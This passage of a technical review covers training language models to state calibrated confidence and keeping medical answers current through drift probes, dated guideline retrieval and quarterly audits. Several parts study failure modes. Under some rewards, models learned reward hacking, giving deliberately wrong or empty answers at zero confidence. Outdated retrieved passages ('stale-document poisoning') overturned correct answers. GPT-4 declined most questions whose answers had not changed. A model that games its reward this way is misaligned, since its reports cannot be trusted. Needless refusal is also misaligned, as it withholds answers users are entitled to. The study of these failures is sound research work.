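Correctness also has to count at least as much as the Brier score in the reward. If it counted half as much, an honest report would earn $p^2 - p/2$ on average, which is negative when $p$, the chance of a correct answer, is below 50%. On these hard questions, the model would earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence, which earns zero.

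### Why a log score can backfire

The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule. It gives $\ln q$ for a correct answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, so it punishes confident errors much more severely. A wrong answer at 99% confidence costs 4.6, and one at 100% costs infinitely much. If a developer puts this score into the RLCR reward in place of the Brier score, an honest report earns

$$E[R] = p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

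For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0, because $\ln 1 = 0$. The model would therefore earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues built a toy task to test whether a model would learn to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The model sees up to five past draws from five options with fixed but hidden probabilities, then predicts the next draw. It can also reply "-1", which is never correct. After training with the log score, the model replied "-1" nearly every time, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero. After training with the Brier score, it got 34.4% right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02.

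The prompt in this task describes the escape route, which makes it easy to find. Training doesn't always lead a model to exploit this flaw in the reward. On HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the log score did little harm. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier score, and ECE was 0.07, compared with 0.03.

Rewarding Doubt uses the log score safely by separating the answer from the confidence. The model writes its answer first. Training then treats the answer as fixed and rewards only the confidence that follows, so a deliberately wrong answer brings no gain. For a fixed answer, the expected reward is $p\ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$. Its slope is

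$$\frac{p}{q} - \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

which is zero only at $q = p$. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also limit the confidence in the formula to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so that one error can't produce an infinite penalty.

The separation also matters for the Brier score. When Damani and colleagues rewarded whole replies only for calibration, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

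Rewarding Doubt holds the answers fixed and trains only the model's stated confidence. A developer who has already validated a clinical model's answers may prefer that, while one who is still training the model to answer can use RLCR to train answers and confidence together.

### Results on general questions

For RLCR, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, which are mixed with irrelevant ones. The researchers removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong and finally its confidence in the answer.

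| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

Rewarding only correctness made the model much more accurate but left its confidence useless, with nearly every score between 90% and 100%. RLCR was about one point less accurate but almost eliminated the calibration error. It also did slightly better than the classifier, which requires a second model of the same size.

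RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the model rewarded only for correctness. A model that gave every answer the same confidence, equal to its accuracy $p$, would score $p(1-p)$, or about 0.235 at 62.1% accuracy. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing overconfidence, and a small part came from telling right answers from wrong ones, which is what helps a reader find errors.

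The reward improved calibration more than the instruction to reflect did. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its own uncertainty lowered ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis still had an ECE of 0.09, and its replies were less than half as long.

RLCR worked less well on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose ECE was still 0.23 after training, with an AUROC of 0.58. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.26 when trained with the correctness reward and 0.10 when trained with RLCR. The separate classifier also had an ECE of 0.10, and it was better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR.

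Another test in the same study needs no answer key. If a question has only one right answer, the confidences that a model gives to different answers should add up to no more than 100%. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals were close to 100%. On other question sets they often exceeded 100%, so the model was placing too much confidence in answers that contradicted each other. Developers could run this test on new clinical questions before anyone has marked the answers.

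*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reward as RLCR, written in different notation. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A constant forecast would have scored 0.230, so the model learned a fair amount about which of its answers were right.

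They also trained a model to write a marker of uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning, when a search could still help. A correct answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. Under this scoring, using the marker gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is below about 57%. Across six question sets, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%.

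Accuracy in that experiment rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the gain may be mostly due to formatting. The untrained model ended only 59% of its replies with the required answer line. If every reply without that line counted as wrong, about 30% of the replies with it were correct.

In Rewarding Doubt, Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, to state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. They then tested it on medical exam questions from MedQA without further training. The table also includes a probe, a small network they trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer was correct.

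| Method | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | MedQA ECE | MedQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Agreement of ten answers | 0.11 | 0.82 | not reported | not reported |
| Probe | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.66 |

On TriviaQA, the trained model's single stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers better than sampling ten answers did, with a fraction of the computation. The probe was as well calibrated as the trained model on TriviaQA but did much worse on MedQA. Accuracy stayed at about 63% on TriviaQA and 51% on MedQA, as intended.

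The researchers also had the model state a confidence after each item in a list of answers, which is closer to what a treatment plan needs. After the model was trained on such lists, its ECE fell from 0.53 to roughly 0.1, and its AUROC rose from 0.60 to about 0.7.

The two studies got different results from training confidence separately. In one version, Damani and colleagues rewarded only the analysis and the confidence, and got an ECE of 0.08 but an AUROC of only 0.53. They used the Brier score and started from the correctness-trained model, which already stated 90% confidence or more nearly every time. That starting point is a plausible reason for the poor discrimination.

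### Radiology reports, medical images and clinical notes

*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) extended Rewarding Doubt to chest X-rays. Its method, ConRad, trains MedGemma-4B, a small medical model that accepts images, to write a report and then a confidence score from 0 to 10. As before, training adjusts only the confidence.

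A whole report is rarely completely right or wrong, so an automated judge called GREEN compares it with the radiologist's report and gives it a grade $s$ from 0 to 1, based on matching findings and clinically significant errors. If $q$ is the model's stated confidence as a fraction, the reward is proportional to $s\ln q + (1-s)\ln(1-q)$, which is highest on average when $q$ equals the expected grade. A confidence score of 3 out of 10 therefore predicts a grade of 0.3. Radiologists using the score would have to know that it doesn't mean the report has a 30% chance of being correct.

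Training with ConRad on 3,000 examples lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.642 to 0.106, while supervised training on the grades lowered it to 0.206. The grades averaged only about 0.25, so a model that always wrote 2 or 3 out of 10 would also have a low ECE. The correlation between confidence score and grade is better evidence, and it was 0.14 before training, 0.16 after supervised training and 0.43 after ConRad.

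In another version, the model states a confidence after every sentence, and the judge decides whether the radiologist's report supports that sentence. ECE fell from 0.438 to 0.239, and AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.63. The judge found support for 42% of all 6,317 sentences, 56% of the 2,106 with a confidence of at least 8, and 64% of the 53 with a confidence of 10. The scores are useful for ranking sentences, but a radiologist who treated a 10 as certain would be misled about a third of the time, or possibly less, because some of the unsupported sentences may be true findings that the original report didn't mention.

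Three raters also assessed 50 reports. ConRad's report scores correlated at 0.27 with the raters' average ratings, up from 0.07 for the untrained model. The researchers describe the scores as well aligned with clinicians' judgement, which overstates the result. With 50 reports, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.27 runs from about 0 to 0.5.

Senoglu and colleagues wanted confidence to depend on what the image shows. They took 4,000 multiple-choice questions about medical images from the OmniMedVQA dataset and made four versions of each by combining the real image or a black one with the original answer options or altered ones. One term in the loss requires confidence to change as much as accuracy does between versions. If accuracy drops from 80% to 30% when the image is black, confidence should also drop by 50 points.

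Another part of the loss, called an anchor, pulls every score towards 50%, because without it the model moved to extreme values. In the final settings for MedGemma, the anchor had four times the weight of the term that matches confidence to the success rate. With those two terms alone, the best confidence for a question with an 80% success rate would be 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 50, or 56%, so the combined loss is no longer a proper scoring rule.

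On new questions from OmniMedVQA, MedGemma's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 and its Brier score improved from 0.219 to 0.111, but its ECE worsened from 0.146 to 0.184. The anchor is probably the cause. The trained model answered 80% of these questions correctly, so a pull towards 50% would make it underconfident. This is relatively easy to correct after training because the model's confidence scores already usually rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

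*CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts outcomes from clinical notes, such as death within seven days of discharge. A language model, BioGPT, converts the note into a numerical summary, several small classifiers each compute a risk from it, and the system averages the risks. The language model doesn't write out a confidence itself. Training adds a penalty for confident mistakes and a term that pulls each predicted risk towards the death rate among similar patients. If 3 of a patient's 30 closest matches died, for instance, the term pulls the prediction towards 10%.

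For seven-day mortality, the Brier score improved from 0.032 to 0.015 and AUROC from 0.85 to 0.89. However, only 0.88% of these patients died, so forecasting a 0.88% risk for everyone would give a better Brier score of about 0.009. For 30-day mortality, CURA scored 0.038, and a constant forecast would again be better, at 0.028. A likely reason is that the training loss gives extra weight to deaths because they are rare, which pushes the predicted risks too high. CURA ranks patients well, but its predicted risks need recalibrating before anyone quotes them to a patient.

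The CURA researchers also report fewer cases of "false reassurance", in which a patient who died had a low predicted risk and low uncertainty. This measure can penalise accurate forecasts, because the researchers count a risk below about 1.3% as reassuring, and when fewer than 1% of patients die, many accurate forecasts will be that low.

### Signs that training has gone wrong

A simple warning sign is that the model states only a few different confidence values. Wang and colleagues tested three open reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B, before any confidence training. The models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of replies, and their confidence was high even for wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise, because the model only shifted between a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one maths test than on an easier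 one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The cause lies in how reinforcement learning works. A model gets feedback only on the numbers it writes, and the change in its preference $\eta_i$ for a number $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of writing that number, $u_i$ is its expected reward and $J$ is the average reward. Suppose a model is right half the time, writes 95% in 98 of 100 replies and writes 50% in only one. The reward for 50% is about 0.2 above the average, but multiplying by $\pi_i = 0.01$ leaves a push of just 0.002 towards the best possible number.

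To avoid this, they add a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. It uses the mixed targets described earlier, with equal numbers of examples at each level of confidence. The model learns confidence from all its replies but reasoning only from the correct ones, so it doesn't copy its own mistakes. They report better calibration and discrimination, with similar accuracy, for five reinforcement learning methods on 16 maths and general reasoning benchmarks.

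Bunched scores sometimes spread out without this step. Llama-3-8B also wrote mostly 8 or above before Rewarding Doubt training, and its scores were well spread afterwards. It had only 11 numbers to choose from, and training acted only on the confidence, which may have made the lower numbers easier to find. Separate histograms of the stated scores for right and wrong answers will show whether a particular model's scores are bunched.

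Confidence training can also make answers less accurate, especially on questions unlike the training set. In their maths experiments, Damani and colleagues tried a supervised warm-up on 500 written analyses of uncertainty. The warm-up improved calibration but lowered accuracy on non-maths questions from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

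Senoglu and colleagues prevent damage to the model's other abilities by penalizing it during training for moving away from the original model's answers. Without the penalty, MedGemma lost only 2 points of accuracy on the training topic but 15 on one unfamiliar set of image questions and 11 on another, so testing on the training topic alone would reveal little of the damage. Qwen2-VL, the other model they trained, also stopped following the required format for confidence in about 22% of its replies.

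The remaining sign is a good ECE with poor discrimination. On MedXpertQA, a very hard set of medical image questions, MedGemma's ECE improved from 0.656 to 0.184 after training, but its AUROC was 0.51, no better than chance. The model was right 23% of the time, so scores of around 42% would produce an ECE of 0.184, and the anchor alone could account for such scores.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Rewarding Doubt by contrast raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.64 but left ECE almost unchanged, at 0.29. It is therefore worth reporting ECE, AUROC and the Brier score together, along with the Brier score of a constant forecast for comparison.

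### A new topic is not a later date

Most of these studies include tests on data unlike the training set. Each pair of figures in the table lists the untrained model first, then the trained model.

| Method and training data | Test data | What changed | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, HotpotQA | Six general sets | Topic and format | 0.40, 0.21 | 0.54, 0.68 |
| RLCR, maths | Five general sets | Topic and format | 0.45, 0.25 | 0.53, 0.60 |
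| Rewarding Doubt, TriviaQA | MedQA | Topic and format | 0.45, 0.11 | 0.51, 0.66 |
| Rewarding Doubt, TriviaQA | CommonsenseQA | Topic and format | 0.28, 0.29 | 0.54, 0.64 |
| ConRad, MIMIC-CXR | IU-Xray | Hospital | 0.31, 0.03 | not reported |
| Senoglu and colleagues, OmniMedVQA | PMC-VQA | Image question set | 0.45, 0.10 | 0.53, 0.64 |
| Senoglu and colleagues, OmniMedVQA | MedXpertQA | Image question set, much harder | 0.66, 0.18 | 0.49, 0.51 |

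Training usually helped, but a model can be well calibrated on the topic it was trained on and poorly calibrated on others. RLCR's ECE was seven times higher on the six general sets than on HotpotQA. ConRad's calibration on IU-Xray was excellent, but no correlation was reported, so it is unclear whether its scores there separate good reports from poor ones. CURA was tested only by five-fold cross-validation on notes from one hospital, so the training and test notes came from the same hospital and period.

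None of these tests uses held-out data from a later period to check whether confidence stays accurate over time. MedQA dates from 2020, four years before Llama 3, so a good result on it can't show that the model's confidence would be accurate on questions about newer medicine.

Calibration may also be harder to maintain as medicine changes than on new topics. When a model knows little about a subject, its answers tend to vary between attempts, and training can link that variation to low confidence. If the model gives the same outdated advice every time, such as the old starting age for mammograms, there is no variation to link to low confidence.

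## Lowering confidence when an answer may be out of date

Developers train a model's confidence against an answer key that reflects the medical advice of the time. In 2022, a model that answered "50, every two years" to the mammogram question with 95% confidence would have scored almost full marks. After the Task Force changed its advice in 2024, the same model would still give the old answer with 95% confidence, because its training never marked that answer wrong. A model can therefore be confident in an outdated answer even if its confidence training had no flaw.

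### Why cutting every score is not enough

Suppose a model answers 1,000 clinical questions with 90% confidence each and gets 900 right. New guidelines then change the correct answer to 80 of the questions, 72 of which the model had right. It now has 828 correct answers, so its accuracy falls to about 83%.

The simplest fix is to lower every confidence score from 90% to 83%. Confidence then matches accuracy on average, but each of the 72 outdated answers still gets 83% confidence, the same as an answer about anatomy that will never change. The table compares this uniform cut with an ideal adjustment that lowers confidence only on the 80 questions whose answers have changed.

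| Confidence after the guidelines change | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left at 90% | 0.07 | 0.148 | 0.50 |
| All cut to 83% | 0 | 0.142 | 0.50 |
| 0% on the changed questions, 90% on the rest | 0 | 0.083 | 0.73 |

The uniform cut in confidence removes the calibration error but barely improves the Brier score. Nearly all of the possible improvement comes from identifying the questions whose answers have changed. Research on stated confidence often leaves such questions out. For example, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) excludes claims whose truth changes over time.

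### Looking for outdated facts inside the model

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal activations reveal that a fact has changed since the model was trained. They wrote 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts with dated histories in Wikidata, a public database. The questions ask who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company in a given year. A fact counted as "drifted" for a model if the right answer for the year in the question took effect after the model's knowledge cutoff.

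For each of six small open models, the researchers trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations at the start of the answer and converts it into a probability that the fact has drifted. On facts the probes had not been trained on, their AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 0.95. Methods based on entropy or on recognising correct answers averaged between 0.49 and 0.57 across the models, close to chance.

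Elbadry and colleagues report that a model tends to repeat the same outdated name in every sample, so agreement between samples can make an outdated answer look reliable. But the near-chance figures understate how useful entropy is to a reader, because the methods had to tell changed facts from unchanged ones, and small models often make up names for both. Comparing outdated answers with correct ones is more relevant. Average entropy was 1.99 for the outdated answers and 1.12 for the correct ones. About 31% of the outdated answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer, compared with the 50% expected if entropy held no information.

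Only changes after a model's cutoff count as drift, so a probe could score well just by using the year in the question, such as 2026. The researchers therefore trained and tested the probes only on questions about years after each model's cutoff. This lowered AUROC by 0.07 on average, to the range given above.

Another control kept the question the same and changed the model. The researchers gave two models identical prompts about facts that had changed between the models' cutoffs, so each fact had drifted only for the model with the earlier cutoff. In twelve pairs of models, the earlier model's probe gave the higher score 97.5% to 99.8% of the time.

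These controls don't settle what the probe detects. A model whose training text ends in 2022 contains no record of a coach appointed in 2024, so the probe can't be detecting the change. It may be estimating how likely a change is, given the kind of fact and the time that has passed. The year could help, since a team is more likely to have a new coach by 2026 than by 2023. The results fit this explanation. The probe did best on Llama 2, which has the earliest cutoff and so the widest range of years, and worst on the three models with the latest cutoff, though it also had fewer drifted facts to learn from on those models.

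Using identical prompts doesn't rule this explanation out, because each probe was trained on labels based on its own model's cutoff. Training a classifier on the same labels, with only the question text as input, would show how much the activations add.

By design, the probe also misses answers that were already outdated at the model's training cutoff. When asked who owned the laptop maker Dynabook in 2020, Llama 2 named Toshiba, although Sharp had taken over before the cutoff. The probe gives such answers low scores because the fact hasn't changed since the cutoff. These errors matter in medicine, where Guan and colleagues and Vladika and colleagues both found that accuracy declined well before the cutoff. If a model with a 2025 cutoff still recommended starting mammograms at 50, the probe would probably not flag it.

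Even a good probe leaves much uncertainty about individual answers when few have changed. If a developer runs a probe with an AUROC of 0.89, the average for the six models, on the 1,000 answers above and accepts false alarms on 10% of the unchanged questions, the probe will flag about 54 of the 80 changed questions and 92 unchanged ones. This assumes its scores are roughly bell-shaped. The right confidence is about 57% for a flagged answer and 87% for the rest. The Brier score would be 0.131, better than the uniform cut's 0.142 but far from the ideal 0.083.

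The evidence is also far from clinical use. The six models have only 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the facts tested change on a definite day, when one person or company replaces another. Elbadry and colleagues acknowledge that evolving scientific consensus would need new tests. Reading the activations requires an open model, and the signal seems to have little effect on the model's answers. When the researchers removed it from Llama 2's activations, none of 300 answers changed. A developer would therefore have to run the probe separately and use its output to adjust the stated confidence.

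### Predicting how long an answer will last

An earlier method estimates the chance of a change from the text alone. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained BERT, a small language model, to predict how long a fact stays true. It gives a probability to each of 13 durations, from seconds to centuries. If $c$ is the original confidence, $m$ is the time since training and $d$ is the duration, the adjusted confidence is

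$$c' = c \cdot P(d \ge m)$$

If a fact has a 70% chance of lasting the three years since training, 90% confidence becomes 63%.

Zhang and Choi tested this on two question-answering systems, T5 and DPR, which were trained on answers from 2018, and graded them against the correct answers from 2021. The answer had changed for 157 of the 322 general questions. T5 answers from memory, while DPR searches a copy of Wikipedia from 2018. For comparison, Zhang and Choi also lowered every confidence score by the same amount, chosen so that the total reduction was the same as with their method.

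| System | Adjustment | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | None | 0.265 | 0.766 |
| T5 | Uniform cut | 0.180 | 0.757 |
| T5 | Predicted duration | 0.131 | 0.765 |
| DPR | None | 0.433 | 0.629 |
| DPR | Uniform cut | 0.259 | 0.627 |
| DPR | Predicted duration | 0.235 | 0.654 |

Adjusting each question separately gave a lower ECE than the uniform cut for both systems. The comparison slightly favors the separate adjustments, because the researchers fixed the size of the uniform cut in advance. Confidence was probably still too high after the adjustment, so a larger uniform cut might have lowered ECE further. AUROC didn't improve for T5 and rose by only 0.025 for DPR, so most of the benefit came from lowering confidence overall, not from finding the outdated answers.

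A more practical test gave mixed results. Zhang and Choi chose a confidence threshold at which 55% of the answers above it were right in 2018. By 2021, 22.4% of DPR's answers above the threshold were right. Cutting confidence uniformly raised this to 25.6%, and adjusting it by duration raised it to 43.5%. For T5, the uniform cut did slightly better, at 30.5% compared with 29.3%.

GPT-4 often declined to answer the same questions because its knowledge might be out of date. It declined 95% of the changed questions but also 79% of the unchanged ones, so its refusals did little to distinguish the two groups.

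The formula treats every fact as if it had become true on the day training ended. Zhang and Choi acknowledge that the start date should count too, and for guidelines it could matter a great deal. Suppose that screening recommendations last between five and ten years, with every length equally likely. The 2016 mammogram advice was already six years old in 2022. The simple formula gives it a 100% chance of lasting two more years, because no recommendation lasts less than five. If $a$ is the age of the advice at the cutoff, the correct factor is

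$$\frac{P(d \ge a+m)}{P(d \ge a)}$$

With $a = 6$ and $m = 2$, this is 0.4 / 0.8, or 50%, so 90% confidence should become 45%.

Later work on how long information stays valid has had mixed success. *Chronocept* (2025) describes a statement's validity as a curve over time, with an adjustable position, width and skew. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025), Pletenev, Marina and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether the answer to a question is stable or likely to change. It outperformed GPT-4.1 at this task. But predicted stability alone was about as good as chance at predicting whether Llama-3.1-8B would answer correctly, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52 on six sets of general questions. Adding it to each of five uncertainty measures raised AUROC in 17 of 30 cases and lowered it in 7.

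That test may underestimate the classifier, because some of the answer keys are out of date. One still lists Beijing as the host of the next Winter Olympics, so a model would get credit for that outdated answer.

*Chronofy* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) makes a document's value decay exponentially with age, at a rate that depends on the type of fact. On 897 news questions, its validity score had an AUROC of 0.479, compared with 0.556 for Gemini 2.5 Flash's own confidence. The score flagged 29% of all answers but only 25% of the confident errors, so flagging the same number of answers at random would have caught slightly more of them. The researchers point out that every passage in the test was already relevant to its question, which left little variation in the validity scores. Their clinical experiment used patient records rather than guidelines. In those records, diagnoses kept their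 value and laboratory results lost it fastest.

None of these studies adjusts confidence in medical answers that have changed. However, medical topics appear to go out of date at different rates. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* compares an older set of cancer questions with the current guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a US alliance of cancer centres. For liver cancer, 92.2% of the questions still matched the guidelines, compared with only 43.8% for non-small-cell lung cancer.

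A model that scored 90% on both groups of questions under the old answers, and never changed its replies, would now score about 83% on liver cancer and 39% on lung cancer. Lowering confidence by the same amount across all of oncology would be badly wrong for both. Experts counted one to three guideline updates a year for liver cancer and four to six for lung cancer, so a developer might be able to use revision histories to estimate the risk that an answer is out of date. The estimate would also have to include the time since the last relevant revision, for the reason given above.

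### Retrieving the current guideline

Lower confidence can warn a doctor but can't supply the new recommendation. A retrieval system can supply it by searching a library of documents for each question and adding the relevant passages to the prompt. But search tools gave limited help in the tests by Guan and colleagues, and Zeng and colleagues found that models often apply only part of a revision. The system may also retrieve an old document.

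*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured this with 317 reversals of official advice or rules, 87 of them in medicine. One concerns the routine use of beta-blockers after a heart attack in patients whose hearts still pump normally. The researchers selected questions that a model answered correctly without any document, then added a short passage with the old advice.

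When the prompt presented the passage without comment, its outdated advice overturned 37% of a Qwen model's correct answers and 30% of a Llama model's. Telling the models to follow the passage raised these figures to 75% and 66%. With that instruction, the larger Llama-70B lost 91% of its correct medical answers. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 lost 74 of 83 correct answers.

The instruction was to prefer the document to prior knowledge, so the highest figures partly measure how well the models follow instructions. The figures without the instruction better reflect ordinary retrieval, and losing about a third of the correct answers would still be serious. Models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they can use retrieved advice but often fail to detect that it is out of date.

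Putting a date on the document isn't enough. For 50 reversals with a clear end date, Ahmed and colleagues gave four open models the same old document and changed only the question's date, from before the end date to after it. The models' answers changed only slightly. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen-72B answered correctly on both dates in all 50 cases. Llama-70B did so in 47 cases, or in all 50 when a small table gave the dates. Smaller models improved less.

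The library entry for the old mammogram advice should therefore read "valid from 2016 to April 2024, then replaced" rather than just "2016". Ranking newer documents higher also helps if the dates are accurate. Ahmed and colleagues found that ranking by relevance, date and signs of replacement reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. But giving recency too much weight can reduce accuracy, which fell from 45.0% to 38.1% when Syed and colleagues ranked by recency in their news test.

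The library also needs updating. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a retrieval system for the guidelines of NICE, the UK's main guideline body, based on a copy from July 16, 2025, which can't include later revisions. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that guidelines can fall behind the evidence between revisions, and that models trained mostly on US medical text may default to US practice. Each library entry therefore needs to list its country as well as its dates.

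Giving a model current documents doesn't ensure that its confidence is accurate. When Zhang and Choi gave DPR a 2021 copy of Wikipedia, its accuracy rose from 17.1% to 19.6%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.370. Even with the old copy, adjusting confidence by how long each answer was predicted to stay true had lowered ECE to 0.235. DPR is much weaker than current models, so these results are weak evidence about a modern system. Ahmed and colleagues measured only models' answers, not their confidence, so their study doesn't show how sure a model is when it repeats an expired guideline.

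Predicted duration can also help decide when to search. Zhang and Choi used DPR with the 2021 copy when a change was at least 50% likely, and otherwise let T5 answer from memory. This combination searched for only 46% of the questions and got 20.5% of all questions right, slightly more than searching every time.

### Teaching the model the new answer

A developer can also train the new recommendations into the model. *Dense Clinical Contrasts* took recommendations from NCCN guidelines and asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, whether each was correct and, when it rejected a current one, what it would advise instead. A larger model then turned each pair, the current recommendation and Qwen's alternative, into exam-style cases. The format that worked best presents several similar patients with one shared list of answers, and the model must match each patient to the right answer.

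This exam-style training raised accuracy on 1,992 cancer-staging cases from 57.6% to 64.8%. Two retrieval methods reached about 60%. Two editing methods, which change specific facts in a model's weights, reached 57.9% and 63.8% but damaged the model's other abilities. Editing lowered the model's score on HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' conversations with a chatbot, from 0.247 to below 0.10, while the exam-style training raised it to 0.263.

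Much of the gain may come from better general knowledge of cancer staging. Accuracy rose by 7.9 points on cases whose staging rules change often and by 6.3 points on cases whose rules change less. If training had mainly replaced outdated knowledge, the difference between the two gains should have been larger.

The study reports no calibration results, so it doesn't show whether confidence rises in step with accuracy. A developer should measure calibration again after every update, using a current answer key. On the older lung-cancer questions, whose key is mostly outdated, the trained model's accuracy fell from 32.7% to 23.2%. A model that had correctly learned the new advice would look overconfident when scored against that key.

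### Training on answers that have changed

The most direct remedy would be to include outdated answers in the confidence training and mark them wrong. No published study appears to have tried this with clinical answers, so the following proposal combines findings from separate work.

The developer would keep the model's answers fixed and train only its stated confidence, as in Rewarding Doubt. Otherwise the model could memorize the new answers and return to high confidence without learning which kinds of answer tend to change. Each prompt would include the current date, and the training questions would cover changes after the model's cutoff. For a model with a cutoff in June 2024, the developer could train on changes up to the end of 2025 and test on changes from 2026.

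Training can teach a model that advice on lung-cancer drugs goes out of date sooner than anatomy does, and that the risk grows with time since the cutoff, but it can't teach the model which guideline a panel will revise next. For questions the model can't tell apart, the best confidence is its average accuracy on them. In the 8% example, that would be 83% for every question, unless the wording or topic helped indicate which answers had changed.

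The share of training questions whose answers have changed also affects the confidence a model learns to state. If half of the answers had changed, a model that was previously right 90% of the time would learn to state about 45% confidence. In a clinic where only 8% of the answers had changed, it would be right 83% of the time and far too cautious. The developer should therefore include changed and unchanged questions in realistic proportions, or weight them to match.

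### Choosing a remedy for a medical system

| Remedy | Tested on medical answers? | Evidence about confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drift probe | No | Finds changed facts about office-holders, coaches and owners, but no test of adjusted confidence |
| Expected lifetime by type of question | No, a proposal for medicine | ECE fell by about half on general questions |
| Retrieval of dated guidelines | Yes, for accuracy | None from medicine |
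| Updating the model's knowledge | Yes, for accuracy in oncology | None |
| Changed answers in confidence training | No, a proposal | None |

For a system already in use, a library of guidelines with start and end dates is the best place to start, because it can supply a new recommendation as soon as someone adds it. If the library contains the 2024 mammogram statement, the model can answer "40", with a confidence based on how often it uses retrieved guidelines correctly. If the only match is the expired 2016 entry, the system should search for a replacement before it answers, and state very low confidence in "50" if it finds none. If the search returns nothing, the system can lower the model's original confidence based on how long that type of advice is expected to last.

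Developers should avoid applying these adjustments one on top of another. If a drift probe and a lifetime estimate both give a 30% chance that an answer has changed, they may reflect the same evidence. Applying both would cut 90% confidence to 44%, when a single adjustment, to 63%, could be correct. It is safer to train one small model on recent answers graded against current guidelines, with the probe score, expected lifetime and stated confidence as inputs.

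## Recalibrating and monitoring after release

Recalibrating a model's confidence requires recent graded answers, and the grading has to continue after release because clinicians may not notice a gradual decline.

### A quarterly check

A hospital group whose clinicians put questions to a language model every day could draw a random sample of those questions each quarter. Its staff would remove anything that identifies a patient and store each answer with its stated confidence, date, specialty and exact model version. Clinicians would then mark each answer against the guidance in force on the day the model gave it. For example, they would mark "start mammograms at 50" correct in March 2024 but wrong in May, because the guidance changed in between.

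The staff compare the model's average confidence with its accuracy for the whole quarter, for each specialty, and for topics whose guidelines have recently changed. Before the first check, they should write down how large a gap will lead them to recalibrate, retrain or withdraw the model, because otherwise it is easy to explain away a bad quarter.

A mark goes out of date when the guidance it was based on changes. The March answer still counts as correct in a record of how the model did in March. But if the staff use it in May to adjust future confidence scores, they should first re-mark it as wrong.

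Some monitoring can be done without marking the model's answers. In their review of how medical AI degrades, Guan and colleagues describe comparing a model's outputs with those from an earlier period, including its confidence, its entropy and how often it gives each answer. A sudden change may mean that users have started asking different questions or that the vendor has altered the model. This check takes little enough work to run daily, but it would have missed the mammogram revision, because the model's answer and confidence stayed the same. To catch such cases, someone has to read new guidelines as they appear and search the log for answers they overturn.

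### How many answers to check

If reviewers mark $n$ answers and a share $p$ is correct, the 95% margin of error on the accuracy is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model gets 85% of 400 answers right, the 95% margin of error on its accuracy is about 3.5 percentage points. The model is probably overconfident if its average confidence was 90%, but if it was 87%, the gap could be chance.

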